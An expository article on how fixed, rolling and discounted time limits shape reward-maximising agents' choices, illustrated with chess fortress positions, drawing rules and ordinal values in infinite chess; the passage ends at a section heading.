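# Finite and infinite time limits in the objectives of reward-maximising agents

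## How a time limit enters an agent's objective

Many theories of rational choice describe an agent that acts repeatedly, receives a reward after each action, and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards. Economists describe households and firms this way, and computer scientists use the same description in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The description does not specify how far into the future the sum runs. It may stop at a known last step, cover only the next ten steps, or run forever. The horizon of a decision is the last future step whose reward counts in it. In many tasks the best action is the same for every sensible horizon, but in others it changes with the horizon, which is then as much a part of the agent's objective as the rewards are.

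### Actions, rewards and policies

The usual formal setting divides time into steps. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a real number (Leike 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*). A robot's actions might be motor movements and its observations camera images, while its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. Rewards can be much sparser in a board game. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides 2016) describes the game of Go with a reward of 0 in every position until one player wins, and then +1 or −1.

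The history is the record of everything the agent has done and received so far. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history. The agent should compare policies rather than single actions, because the value of an action now depends on what the agent will do later. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent compares the expected sums of reward of its policies.

### Four ways to add up rewards

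Let k be the present step and $r_k$ the reward at that step. With a fixed limit, the agent maximises the sum up to a last step m, set once for its whole life:

$$r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m$$

An objective with a fixed time limit is right when the agent's lifetime is known. Hutter (2000) points out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that the lifetime is seldom known, since how long people let a system run often depends on how well it performs. An agent with a fixed limit may also behave differently as the limit approaches, because with one step left, only the next reward matters.

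A rolling limit stays h steps ahead of the present:

$$r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_{k+h-1}$$

At every step, the agent maximises the sum of its next h rewards. It therefore always acts as though it had h steps left, and it never reaches the last one. Control engineers call this receding-horizon control.

The discounted endless sum has no last step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

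$$r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$$

If no reward is larger than R, the discounted sum is at most R/(1−γ), so bounded rewards always give a finite total. For example, with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 20.

The undiscounted endless sum gives every future reward full weight:

$$r_k + r_{k+1} + r_{k+2} + \dots$$

The undiscounted sum is the simplest of the four to write down, but it often fails to give an answer. Poole and Mackworth, in *Decision Processes*, compare receiving one dollar at every step with receiving a hundred dollars at every step. Both totals are infinite, so the sum cannot rank the second stream above the first. Other streams have no total. If the rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. Dividing by the number of steps gives the average reward, which is a different objective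 with its own problems. The undiscounted sum works when rewards eventually stop. In a game whose only reward comes with the result, the total is that one reward, or zero if the game never ends.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Models of Optimal Behavior*, built a small environment in which these choices lead to different behaviour. The agent picks one of three paths at the start and makes no further decisions. The totals they give match rewards of 2 per step from the third step on the first path, 10 from the sixth on the second, and 11 from the seventh on the third. Over five steps the totals are 6, 0 and 0, so the first path is best. With an endless sum discounted at γ = 0.9 they are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly best. Kaelbling and her co-authors also name the second path as the best over 1,000 steps, but this looks like a slip, because 995 rewards of 10 total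 9,950 and 994 rewards of 11 total 10,934. The third path's total exceeds the second's from the seventeenth step on.

### How far a discounted sum reaches

A discounted sum runs for ever, yet most of its weight lies near the present. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures this with the effective horizon, the smallest number of steps h such that the rewards from step k+h onward carry no more than half of the total weight. With a constant discount factor the share of the weight beyond h steps is $\gamma^h$. Setting that share to one half gives

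$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

rounded up to a whole step. For γ = 0.95 this is about 14 steps, and for γ = 0.99 about 69. Leike's version of the definition allows any share in place of one half, and the figures grow quickly when the share is stricter.

| Discount factor γ | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 90% | Steps holding 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 45 | 90 |
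| 0.99 | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Changing the second or third decimal of γ therefore greatly changes how far ahead an agent looks. For example, *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that maximises reward alone with one that also values information, in tasks where the agent can make observations before committing to a choice. On the two tasks that called for several observations, the planners behaved alike at γ = 0.9, because the benefit of a well-informed choice came too late to justify the observations. At γ = 0.99, the information-valuing planner succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other.

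Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect the agent's choices. Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, which holds if the rewards are of similar size. At that discount factor, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.006, so it can outweigh an immediate reward if it is 170 times as large. Under a fixed or rolling limit, no reward beyond the limit counts, whatever its size.

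Discounting also has an exact reading as a risk of death. Suppose that the agent gives all rewards equal weight but may not live to collect them: after each step it survives to the next with probability γ, whatever it does. It is sure of $r_k$, it collects $r_{k+1}$ with probability γ, and it collects $r_{k+2}$ with probability γ². Its expected undiscounted total is the discounted sum, term by term. Van Roy (2025), in *Objectives*, writes the same identity with a random lifespan T:

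$$\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T-1}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_{t+1} \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows t steps of delay. On the left, that reward appears in every lifespan longer than t. Those lifespans have a total probability of $\gamma^t$, which is the reward's weight on the right. The average lifespan is 1/(1−γ), or 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The median lifespans are 14 and 69 steps respectively, equal to the effective horizons.

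If γ is read as the probability that the agent survives each step, its expected remaining time never shrinks. After ten thousand steps at γ = 0.99 it still expects another hundred, while an agent with a fixed limit has ten thousand fewer steps left than when it began. Discounting is equivalent to this random ending only if the agent's actions don't affect its survival. If some actions are dangerous, the danger belongs in the description of the environment, because γ can't represent it. This reading is also optional. Kaelbling and her co-authors also interpret γ as an interest rate or as a mathematical device that keeps the sum finite.

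### What the agent values and how far it can compute

All four sums define the agent's objective, but they don't specify how to find the best policy. The usual method is search, in which a program works through possible sequences of actions and their consequences. The program stops after some number of moves, called the search depth, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With three actions per step, there are nearly 4.8 million sequences of length 14. Search depth is a limit on computation, so a faster machine can allow a deeper search without changing the objective.

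People often use "horizon" for both the time limit in an agent's objective and how far ahead its planner looks. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a forum post about the chess program Stockfish, discusses a drawn position that the program scores as winning and attributes the error to "too short a time horizon". But a win, a draw or a loss counts the same for a chess program whenever it comes, so the error came from the limit on its search, not from a time limit in its objective. Aslanides' software for experimenting with reward-maximising agents has separate settings for the discount function and the planner's look-ahead.

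Leike proves a bound on the error from using a short search for a long objective, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their total is rescaled to the same range. Ignoring everything after the first d steps changes the value of a policy by at most the share of the weight that lies beyond them, which is $\gamma^d$ for a constant discount factor. To keep this bound within one per cent, a program needs to search to a depth of 90 at γ = 0.95 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the bound is uninformative at any depth.

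Programs get round this with a leaf evaluation, an estimated score for the position where the search stops before the game has ended. In chess, the idea goes back to *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), which proposed searching to a limited depth, with each side picking its best move, and scoring the final positions with an approximate formula. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) explains that a perfect evaluation would need only three values: 1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. A program that had it could play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Since nobody has such a function for chess, programs use estimates on a more or less continuous scale.

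In general, a search of depth d scores a line of play as

$$r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_{k+d-1} + \gamma^{d}\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the leaf evaluation of the situation reached after d steps. It stands in for all the rewards between the end of the search and the end of the objective. If it is accurate, a shallow search serves a distant goal perfectly well. If it is missing, the program chooses exactly as an agent with a rolling limit of d steps would, which is one reason why the two limits are so easy to confuse. Chess is an extreme case. There is no discounting, and no reward arrives before the game is over, so on any line that does not finish within the search the leaf evaluation is the whole score.

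*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a planner that uses this formula with a learned estimate as the leaf evaluation. In one simulated control task, versions that looked 5 and 9 steps ahead reached the same final performance, but the 9-step version reached it sooner. Looking further ahead can also reduce performance when the program searches in a learned model of its environment, because small errors in the model's predictions accumulate. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best look-ahead on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were between 9 and 86 per cent lower than at the standard 6 steps. Every run used the same trained model and the same reward to measure success.

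A designer can lower the discount factor, γ, for the same reason. *POMRL* (2022) distinguishes the discount factor an agent plans with from the one its designers use to judge the result. The best planning factor was lower when the agent had little data and rose as the data grew. A low γ in a program is therefore weak evidence that its designers care little about the distant future.

### Two limits, two choices

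A three-step example illustrates this. An agent chooses once, at step 1, between taking and waiting. Taking gives rewards of 1, 0 and 0 at steps 1, 2 and 3, while waiting gives 0, 0 and 3. There are no rewards after step 3.

With a fixed limit of m = 2, taking is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, so the agent takes. With m = 3, taking is still worth 1 but waiting is worth 3, so the agent waits. An agent that maximises a discounted sum values waiting at 3γ², which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.58. If γ is interpreted as the chance of surviving each step, the agent waits when its chance of surviving to the third step is greater than one in three.

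Suppose the limit is m = 3, but the program can search only two steps deep and its leaf evaluation is zero everywhere. It takes rather than waits, like the agent whose limit is m = 2. Searching one step deeper would change its choice, and so would a leaf evaluation above 1 for the position reached by waiting. Neither would change the choice of the agent with m = 2, because its sum doesn't include the third reward.

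## A chess position that is drawn only if one side never captures

The forum post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* was later retitled *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. Its main example is a chess position in which White has extra rooks that achieve nothing unless Black takes them. As long as Black declines and moves his king back and forth, White cannot make progress. Chess players call this a fortress, a position in which the side with less material cannot lose as long as it keeps its set-up. Black's draw has no last step, because he must refuse the rooks on every move.

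The author reports that Stockfish scores the position as clearly winning for White. The score changes only after enough moves have been played for the search to reach a draw under the fifty-move rule, which a player can claim once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The author puts Stockfish's Elo rating at 3700, against a human record of 2882, so general weakness doesn't explain the mistake. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, reportedly does no better on such positions. These are one player's observations, not a systematic test, but other people had reported similar behaviour in earlier programs.

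### Penrose's version

The idea is older than the post. *Computer Judgment* (Whittington, 1995) was part of a newsgroup discussion of a position that the mathematician Roger Penrose had used to show that chess programs lack judgment. A review in the magazine Plus confirms that Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* has an example of this kind, in which a barrier of pawns secures a draw. In the newsgroup's diagram, White is defending and moves next. Capital letters stand for White's king and pawns, and small letters stand for Black's king, rooks, bishop and pawns.

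```
8  . . . . . . k r
7  . . . . . b . p
6  . . p . . . p P
5  r p P p . p P .
4  p P . P p P . .
3  P . . . P . . .
2  . K . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Each white pawn stands directly in front of a black one, so no pawn can advance. Black's rooks and bishop cannot get past this wall of pawns, and White's king can move around the first two ranks for ever. The only possible capture is the white pawn on b4 taking the rook on a5. This wins a rook but removes a pawn from the wall, which frees Black's pawn on b5 to move. According to the newsgroup's account of Penrose's example, a computer playing White took the rook and lost.

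Hartston (1996), in the newspaper article *Chess / Deep Blue seizure*, gave a position with the same capture and the same refutation, and concluded that "machine thought has problems with the concept of eternity". He wrote that most computers would take the rook because it is better to be one rook behind than two. Some programs had special code for completely blocked pawns, so he also offered a variant with a white bishop on b4 in place of the pawn. The bishop must not take the rook either, but the special code no longer applied.

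### The defender's choice under different time limits

A toy model isolates the effect of the time limit. At each step the defender either refuses or captures. Refusing gives a reward of 0 and returns the game to the same position. Capturing at step t gives a reward of 1 at each step from t to t+10, while the defender has the extra material, and then −100 at step t+11, when it is checkmated. There are no rewards after that. The defender knows all this and can compute as far ahead as it likes, so any mistake comes from its objective, not its search.

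Let L be the last step whose reward the defender counts. A capture at step t, with t no later than L, is then worth

$$C(t,L)=\begin{cases} L-t+1 & \text{if } L\le t+10\\ -89 & \text{if } L\ge t+11\end{cases}$$

The −89 is eleven rewards of 1 together with the −100. A capture is profitable only if the mate falls after L.

With a rolling limit of h steps, the defender's sum at step k ends at step L = k+h−1. If h is 11 or less, the mate that follows an immediate capture comes after step L, so the sum doesn't include it. Capturing now is then worth h, capturing one step later is worth h−1, and never capturing is worth 0, so the defender captures immediately.

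At h = 12 the sum extends just far enough to include the mate that follows an immediate capture, so that capture is worth −89. A capture at the next step would put the mate one step beyond the limit, so it is worth the full 11, and any later capture is worth less. The best plan is therefore to refuse now and capture at the next step. At that step the limit has also moved on by one, and the same calculation gives the same answer. The defender therefore never captures, although at every step it plans to capture at the next one. It also never captures under longer rolling limits. With h = 20, for example, the best plan is always to capture nine steps later.

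With a fixed limit of m = 50, L stays at 50. A capture at any step up to 39 brings mate by step 50 and is worth −89. A capture at step 40 earns the defender a reward of 1 at each step from 40 to 50, for a total of 11, and the mate at step 51 doesn't count. So the defender plans to refuse 39 times and capture at step 40, and it follows this plan without changing it.

A larger m delays the capture but does not prevent it. With m = 5,000, the defender holds the fortress for 4,989 steps and captures at step 4,990. The best total is 11 for every m of 11 or more.

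With no time limit, the undiscounted sum of rewards counts every mate. A capture is then worth −89 whenever it happens and refusing for ever is worth 0, so the defender always refuses and the best total is 0. Under a fixed time limit, the best total stays at 11 however long the limit is made. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, keeps the time limit m finite mainly because the limit as m grows might not exist. Here that limit exists but is 11, which differs from the best total with no time limit.

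For a discounted endless sum, an immediate capture is worth

$$\sum_{i=0}^{10}\gamma^{i}-100\,\gamma^{11}=\frac{1-\gamma^{11}}{1-\gamma}-100\,\gamma^{11}$$

Waiting j steps before capturing multiplies the expression by γ to the power j. Delay can shrink a gain or a loss but can't change its sign, so the defender captures at once if the expression is positive and never if it is negative. Capturing is slightly better at γ = 0.74, where the two terms are 3.71 and 3.64, but refusing is better at γ = 0.75, where they are 3.83 and 4.22. The better choice switches at a γ of about 0.741.

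| Objective | What the defender does | Total it expects at step 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling limit of h steps, h from 1 to 11 | Captures at step 1 | h | Mated at step 12 |
| Rolling limit of 12 steps or more | Always plans a later capture, never makes it | 11 | Draw |
| Fixed limit of 50 | Refuses 39 times, captures at step 40 | 11 | Mated at step 51 |
| Undiscounted endless sum | Refuses for ever | 0 | Draw |
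| Discounted, γ below about 0.741 | Captures at step 1 | More than 0 | Mated at step 12 |
| Discounted, γ above about 0.741 | Refuses for ever | 0 | Draw |

At γ = 0.75, the discounted defender has an effective horizon of only three steps, yet it refuses to capture because the penalty of 100 for being mated eleven steps later outweighs the gains even after discounting. A defender with a rolling limit of eleven steps gives the first eleven rewards full weight but leaves out the mate altogether, so it captures and loses. If the penalty were 20, the discounted defender would need a γ above about 0.91 to refuse. If the penalty were 11 or less, no γ below 1 would make it refuse.

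Only the defender with a rolling limit of 12 or more holds the draw while expecting a different outcome. At every step it expects 11 points and receives none. An observer who saw only its moves could not distinguish it from a defender that maximises the undiscounted endless sum.

### Leaf evaluations in an endless line

The rules of chess give no points for holding an extra rook. The toy model, with its rewards of 1, describes an agent whose designer rewards it for material. An ordinary chess program has no such reward, but its leaf evaluation can lead it to make the same capture.

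On the traditional scale a rook is worth five pawns and a bishop three. In Penrose's position White is behind by two rooks and a bishop, or 13 pawns, and taking the rook reduces the deficit to 8. A program that counts only material, and does not search deep enough to see Black break through, scores refusing the rook at −13 and taking it at −8, so it takes the rook. Both scores are wrong, and so is their order, because refusing the rook draws and taking it loses.

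A deeper search can correct the ranking of the moves by reaching the damage that follows the capture. One user in the newsgroup discussion gave Penrose's position to the program Grandmaster Chess on a 33 MHz Macintosh. After about an hour and twenty minutes, at a depth of 17, the program moved the king and gave a score of +0.01, which the user read as a draw. A search of that depth can't have followed the king for fifty moves, and the user didn't explain where the score came from.

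Greater depth doesn't help with the attacker's estimate. Take the attacker's side of a fortress and suppose that the leaf evaluation is +10 in every position that can arise. No reward arrives during the search, so a search of depth d values the position at

$$V_d = \underbrace{0+0+\dots+0}_{d\ \text{steps}}+10 = 10$$

The value is 10 at depths 1, 20 and 1,000. The values converge to 10, but endless play is worth 0. The error comes entirely from the leaf evaluation, since the rewards inside the search correctly add up to 0 at every depth. Searching one step deeper only applies the same mistaken estimate one step later.

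Discounting would close the gap. It would multiply the leaf evaluation at depth d by γ^d, so at γ = 0.95 an estimate of 10 would contribute less than 0.1 at depth 90. But it would also change the attacker's objective, because a real win 90 steps away would be worth less than a hundredth of an immediate one, while in chess a win counts the same whenever it comes.

A wrong value does harm only if it changes what the agent chooses. In another position, which Penrose published in 2017, Black has three extra bishops and no other piece that can move, but White draws by moving his king around. According to ChessBase's *Computer chess history*, programs score this position at 25 to 31 pawns in Black's favour. Dann Corbit, in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, guessed that every strong program would evaluate the position wrongly and still draw the game. Futility Closet (2020) passed on reports that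 Fritz and Stockfish did so. If every quiet bishop move gets the same inflated score, the inflation doesn't favour one over another.

The error matters more when the attacker can still choose whether to enter the fortress. If one line leads to a fortress scored at +10 and another to a real win scored at +8, the program chooses the fortress and gives up the win. The forum post describes such a case. The poster and a friend spent hours on a puzzle in which one line led, ten moves in, to a position where they were a couple of pawns ahead but the other side had a fortress. The engine rejected their answer and recommended a different line. When they stepped through that line, the engine's score soon fell to a draw. The poster no longer has the position, so nobody can check the case.

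Programmers can also correct the leaf evaluation directly. In the 1995 discussion, Walter Ravenek said that his program Arthur had code for such positions, which looked for an unbroken chain of pawns and checked that the stronger side could not capture any of them. He had switched it off because it took up evaluation time and had little practical value. Whittington first agreed that the case was too contrived to be worth the time, but changed his mind two days later because a test for fortresses might help in many other positions.

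### Scoring only finished games

Another remedy is to drop the estimate and score as 0 every line that is unfinished when the program's search stops. This literally applies the rewards that *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes for games such as chess: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and no reward before the end.

Refusing to capture in a fortress then has the right value at every depth. Whether the search follows the king's walk for five moves or five hundred, it finds no result and returns 0. The capture also scores 0 until the search is deep enough to reach the mate, when its score drops to −1. A defender with a shallow search therefore gives both moves the same score. It may capture by accident, but it no longer has the reason to prefer capturing that the material count gave it.

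The cost falls on positions that somebody can win. Suppose that White can force mate in 30 moves and the program searches 20 moves ahead. Every line it examines is unfinished, so it scores the position as 0, just as it would score a fortress. It also scores a move that throws the win away as 0, as long as nothing decisive happens within 20 moves. If n is the number of moves White needs, the computed value is

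$$V_d=\begin{cases}0 & \text{for } d<n\\ 1 & \text{for } d\ge n\end{cases}$$

Unlike the constant +10, these values do reach the true value, but n is unknown. A score of 0 at depth 20 could mean that neither side can force a win, or that a win starts at depth 21.

Most positions in a chess game are far from the end, so a program that scored unfinished lines as 0 would have nothing to guide it through the opening and most of the middlegame. Leaf evaluations solve this problem by treating extra material as a sign of a coming win. That sign is usually reliable, but it fails in a fortress.

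### How the drawing rules end the line

So far the defender's walk has gone on for ever, but the actual rules of chess don't allow that. What either side could force without any drawing rules is a separate mathematical question. The current edition of the Laws of Chess, written by FIDE, the international chess federation, took effect on 1 January 2023 (FIDE, 2023).

Under FIDE's *Article 9*, a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made 50 consecutive moves without a capture or a pawn move. If nobody claims, the game ends as a draw once the position has occurred five times, or once each side has made 75 consecutive moves of this kind, unless the last of them gives checkmate. Positions count as the same only if the same player is to move, the same pieces stand on the same squares and the possible moves are the same.

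The fifty-move limit is a convention. Hashemi (2023), in *The Saving 75-move rule*, traces it to a 1561 book by Ruy López and says it is meant to stop a player from continuing forever in a position nobody can win. Pietro Carrera later thought 24 moves were enough, and La Bourdonnais argued for 60. According to Hashemi, the automatic draw at 75 moves was nine years old in 2023.

Programs usually count in half-moves, each of which is one move by one side. Stockfish declares a draw when more than 99 half-moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move and the position is not mate, according to the test one of its developers quoted in *Draw by 50 move rule or mate*. It thus treats the claim at fifty moves as automatic, which is reasonable in a fortress because the defender will claim the draw.

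If the counter stands at c, every line without a capture or a pawn move now ends after 100 − c half-moves, with a true score of 0 instead of a leaf evaluation. A search that reaches that far gets the right value. From a counter of zero, it would need to search 100 half-moves, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences before pruning, even with only three moves to consider at each turn. Once the counter reaches 70, after 35 quiet moves by each side, a search of 30 half-moves is enough. This explains why, in the forum post, Stockfish's score for the fortress stayed high while the poster played out the moves, then dropped sharply when the end of the count came within the search's range.

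The repetition rule also makes the line finite, but an attacker who thinks he is winning can delay the third occurrence of a position for a long time. Suppose Black moves only the rook on a5 in Penrose's position. The rook has 14 squares behind the wall, excluding those where another white pawn could take it, and White's king has the 16 squares of the first two ranks. With either side to move, there are 14 × 16 × 2 = 448 positions. Each can occur twice before any occurs a third time, so the players might make nearly 900 half-moves before a draw claim was certain to be available. The fifty-move rule cuts this to 100 half-moves.

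During a search, chess programs often score a repeated position as a draw at once, without waiting for its third occurrence. According to a comment in *draw.c*, a source file of the chess program Sjeng, if a position has already occurred earlier in the line under search, the players have found nothing better than to repeat, and searching it again would waste time. This gives the right value to a line in which both sides shuffle back and forth. But if the leaf evaluation gives the attacker +10, the search picks rook moves that avoid repetition, because +10 is higher than the draw score of 0, and it still returns the inflated score.

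Stockfish also lets the counter influence its leaf evaluation. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337* (2019) records a change by Stéphane Nicolet that lowered endgame scores as the counter rose, with fortresses among the cases he had in mind. syzygy (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, quotes a later version of the rule. With v for the estimate and n for the counter in half-moves, the adjusted estimate is

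$$v\left(1-\frac{n}{212}\right)$$

An estimate of +10 becomes 8.1 at a count of 40, 5.8 at 90 and 5.3 at 99. At 100 the draw rule makes the score 0. An earlier version reduced the score steadily to 0 at a count of 100, but automatic tuning replaced it with the weaker reduction, which later tuning left mostly unchanged. syzygy suggests that a program may be improving its position slowly during a long run of quiet moves, and that a steeper reduction would make it act too hastily. Because the adjusted score still jumps at a count of 100, the search has to reach that count to find the true value.

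Once the search reaches the fifty-move draw, an attacking program can choose moves that are worse than accepting the draw. It now scores quiet play at 0, but giving up a pawn resets the counter, so if the leaf evaluation after the sacrifice is still +3, the program prefers the sacrifice. In the forum thread *A chess problem solvable by intuition but not by computers* (2017), Mathieu Cloutier recalls a game in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura exploited this against the program Rybka. Around move 180, Rybka had a large material advantage and gave back a couple of pawns to avoid the draw. This let Nakamura's own pawns advance, and Rybka's search was too short to find that it could not stop them. Cloutier adds that newer programs don't make this mistake, but Futility Closet reports a similar failure in Penrose's position with three bishops. Some programs on low skill settings refused the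 draw by repetition, gave up their bishops one after another and finally let White's pawn promote to a queen.

The drawing rules also affect the defender whose objective has a fixed limit. Without such a rule, the defender in the toy model eventually captures under any fixed limit of 11 or more. If the game instead ends as a draw after the fiftieth refusal, the last chance to capture is at step 50, and mate would follow at step 61. A defender with a fixed limit of 61 or more counts the mate after every possible capture, so it refuses all fifty times and draws. With a limit from 11 to 60, it still captures ten steps before the limit, so the defender with m = 50 loses as before.

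Hutter's report of 2000 applies the same fact to games in general. If no game can last longer than n moves, shorter games can be padded to length n with dummy moves, and an agent whose time limit is at move n plays perfectly against a perfect opponent. Chess meets this condition because captures and pawn moves eventually run out, and the 75-move rule limits the number of moves between them.

The time limit matters again when the agent plays a series of games within a fixed total number of moves. Hutter notes that the better player will then try to keep games short to fit in more wins, and may prefer a quick draw to a long win. Suppose 120 moves remain, a player normally wins in 20, and winning the present game would take 100. The player would get two wins in total by playing on, but would have time for six after agreeing to an immediate draw.

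## What is proved about chess that can go on for ever

FIDE's drawing rules eventually end the fortress defender's walk, but mathematicians have studied what each side could force if play could go on for ever. *Transfinite Game Values in Infinite Chess* (Evans and Hamkins, 2013) uses a board that extends without limit in every direction. The pieces move as usual, so a rook can travel any finite distance along an open line, but pawns never promote because there is no last rank. There is no standard starting position, so play begins from any chosen position, which may contain infinitely many pieces. Evans and Hamkins drop the fifty-move rule and count endless play as a draw. They don't need the repetition rule, because endless repetition is already a draw.

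Every won game ends after finitely many moves, because checkmate happens at a particular move. But even a million moves without mate don't establish a draw by endless play, because mate may still come later. The only way to establish such a draw is to prove in advance that a player has a policy that avoids mate at every move, as the defender has in a fortress.

### The bound on a finite board

In 1913 Ernst Zermelo asked how long a forced win can take. His paper, which Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translate in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, also counts endless play as a draw, but it deals with the ordinary board, where the number of positions is finite. Zermelo claimed that a player who can force a win can do so in no more moves than there are positions. He argued that a longer win would repeat a position, and that the winner could have won sooner by playing the later moves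 when the position first occurred. Dénes König later noticed that this argument has a gap, because the opponent need not reply the same way both times.

Zermelo then found a proof without the gap, which Larson (2008) explains in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*. Let $M_r$ be the set of positions with White to move in which White can force mate in r moves but no fewer. From a position in $M_r$, with r greater than 1, White makes the first move of a fastest win. Black must have a reply that leads to a position in $M_{r-1}$, because otherwise White could have won faster from the start. So if $M_r$ contains a position, then so does every set from $M_{r-1}$ down to $M_1$. The sets don't overlap. If the longest forced win takes λ moves, there are therefore at least λ different winning positions, and

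$$\lambda \le |M_1|+|M_2|+\dots+|M_\lambda| < t$$

where t is the number of positions with White to move. The last inequality is strict because White cannot win from all of them.

On a finite board, then, a program could evaluate every position correctly by searching a single fixed depth of t moves and scoring unfinished lines as 0, though for chess t is far too large for this to be practical. Actual forced wins can be much shorter. *The bishop and knight checkmate on a large chessboard* (Wästlund, 2025) shows that a king, bishop and knight can mate a lone king on a square board of any size. It also cites a computer calculation by Dan Stronger in which the mate takes at most 93 moves on a 16 by 16 board. How the longest win grows with board size is an open question.

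König extended the result to games with infinitely many positions, provided that each player has only finitely many moves at each turn. Suppose there is no number of moves within which White can guarantee mate. Then, whatever White plays, Black has a reply after which there is still no such number. Otherwise, White would have a move after which every Black reply led to a position with a bound, and the largest of these bounds plus one would be a bound for the original position. Black can keep choosing such replies for ever, so White has no forced win.

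This proof relies on a finite set of numbers having a largest member. If Black has infinitely many replies, their bounds may be 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no largest, and the argument fails. On a board without edges, a single rook can give Black infinitely many replies.

### Ordinal game values

Mathematicians measure such wins with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on into the infinite. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and the first after all of those is ω·2. Every strictly descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a finite number, which leaves only finitely many further steps.

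Evans and Hamkins define the value v(p) of a position p for White as follows:

$$v(p)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if White has already won}\\ \min_q v(q)+1 & \text{if White is to move}\\ \sup_q v(q) & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

Here q ranges over the positions reachable from p in one legal move. When White is to move, the minimum includes only the positions that have a value, and if there are none, p has no value. When Black is to move, p has a value only if Black has a legal move and all his legal moves lead to positions with values. The sup is the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as all of those values.

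A position with a finite value n is a mate in n, counting only White's moves. In a position with value ω, Black is to move and every move lets White mate in some finite number of moves, but there is no largest such number. White is certain to win, but Black can make the game as long as he likes by his choice of first move.

The values also give White a winning policy, which is to always move to a position of smaller value. Black can't raise the value, and a descending sequence of ordinals must end, so the value reaches 0 and White has won. If a position has no value, Black can keep the game in positions without one, and White then never wins. White can therefore force a win from exactly the positions that have a value.

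### A win that no fixed search depth finds

One of Evans and Hamkins's positions with value ω has only a handful of pieces. The ranks are numbered as on an ordinary board but continue past 8. Black has a king on e5, a rook on e6 and two more rooks nearby. White has a queen on the d-file and a rook on the f-file. It is Black's move, and he can avoid a quick mate only by moving the e6 rook up the e-file.

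White then gives check with the rook and the queen in turn. Each check drives the king one square up the file, and since every white move is a check, Black can only respond. This continues until Black's own rook blocks the king. A rook on rank n allows mate in n − 5. If the rook stopped on e10, White mates on his fifth move, with the king on e9, and if it stopped on e100, White needs 95 moves. Black can therefore delay the mate for as long as he likes but can't prevent it.

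Now suppose that a program analyses the position before Black has moved and looks d white moves ahead. Black can put the rook on rank d + 6, which makes it a mate in d + 1, one move too far away for the program to see. If it scores unfinished lines as 0 and a win for White as 1, it computes

$$V_d = 0 \quad\text{for every } d, \qquad\text{while the true value is } 1$$

A search to any fixed depth gives this position the value 0, so the computed values converge to 0 even though the position is a win. A drawn position would also give 0 at every depth, so even the results from all depths together cannot distinguish this win from a draw. Once Black has chosen a square for the rook, however, the mate is a finite number of moves away, and a deep enough search will find it.

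A leaf evaluation that counts material could make things worse. After Black's rook move, White can check from e4, and when Black's king steps aside to f6, White captures the rook. A program that doesn't find the mate might choose this line because it wins a rook. But White's rook has left the f-file, so Black's king escapes. According to Evans and Hamkins, Black can then give up a rook for a white pawn and try to lose his other pieces, because a queen and rook alone cannot mate a king on a board without edges.

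The result does not rule out other ways of finding the win. A leaf evaluation that detected the chase would give the right answer after a search of one move. Evans and Hamkins proved, without a search, that the same pattern of checks works wherever the rook stops.

Brumleve, Hamkins and Schlicht (2012) show in *The mate-in-n problem of infinite chess is decidable* that, given a position with finitely many pieces and a number n, a program can always determine whether White has a mate in n, even though it could never list all the moves. Their proof encodes positions as strings of digits. Bishops, rooks and queens move along straight lines, which can be described using only addition, and a general procedure can decide any statement about whole numbers that involves only addition.

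This doesn't settle whether White has a forced win when n isn't given. A program could test for a mate in 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, but it would never stop on a position with value ω or on a draw. Brumleve and colleagues conjecture that no program can solve the general problem.

They also warn against treating the infinite board as the limit of larger and larger finite ones. Two connected white rooks can mate a king on any large finite board, but on the infinite board the game is a draw, because the rooks have no edge to trap the king against and so no mating position exists.

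### From ω to every countable ordinal

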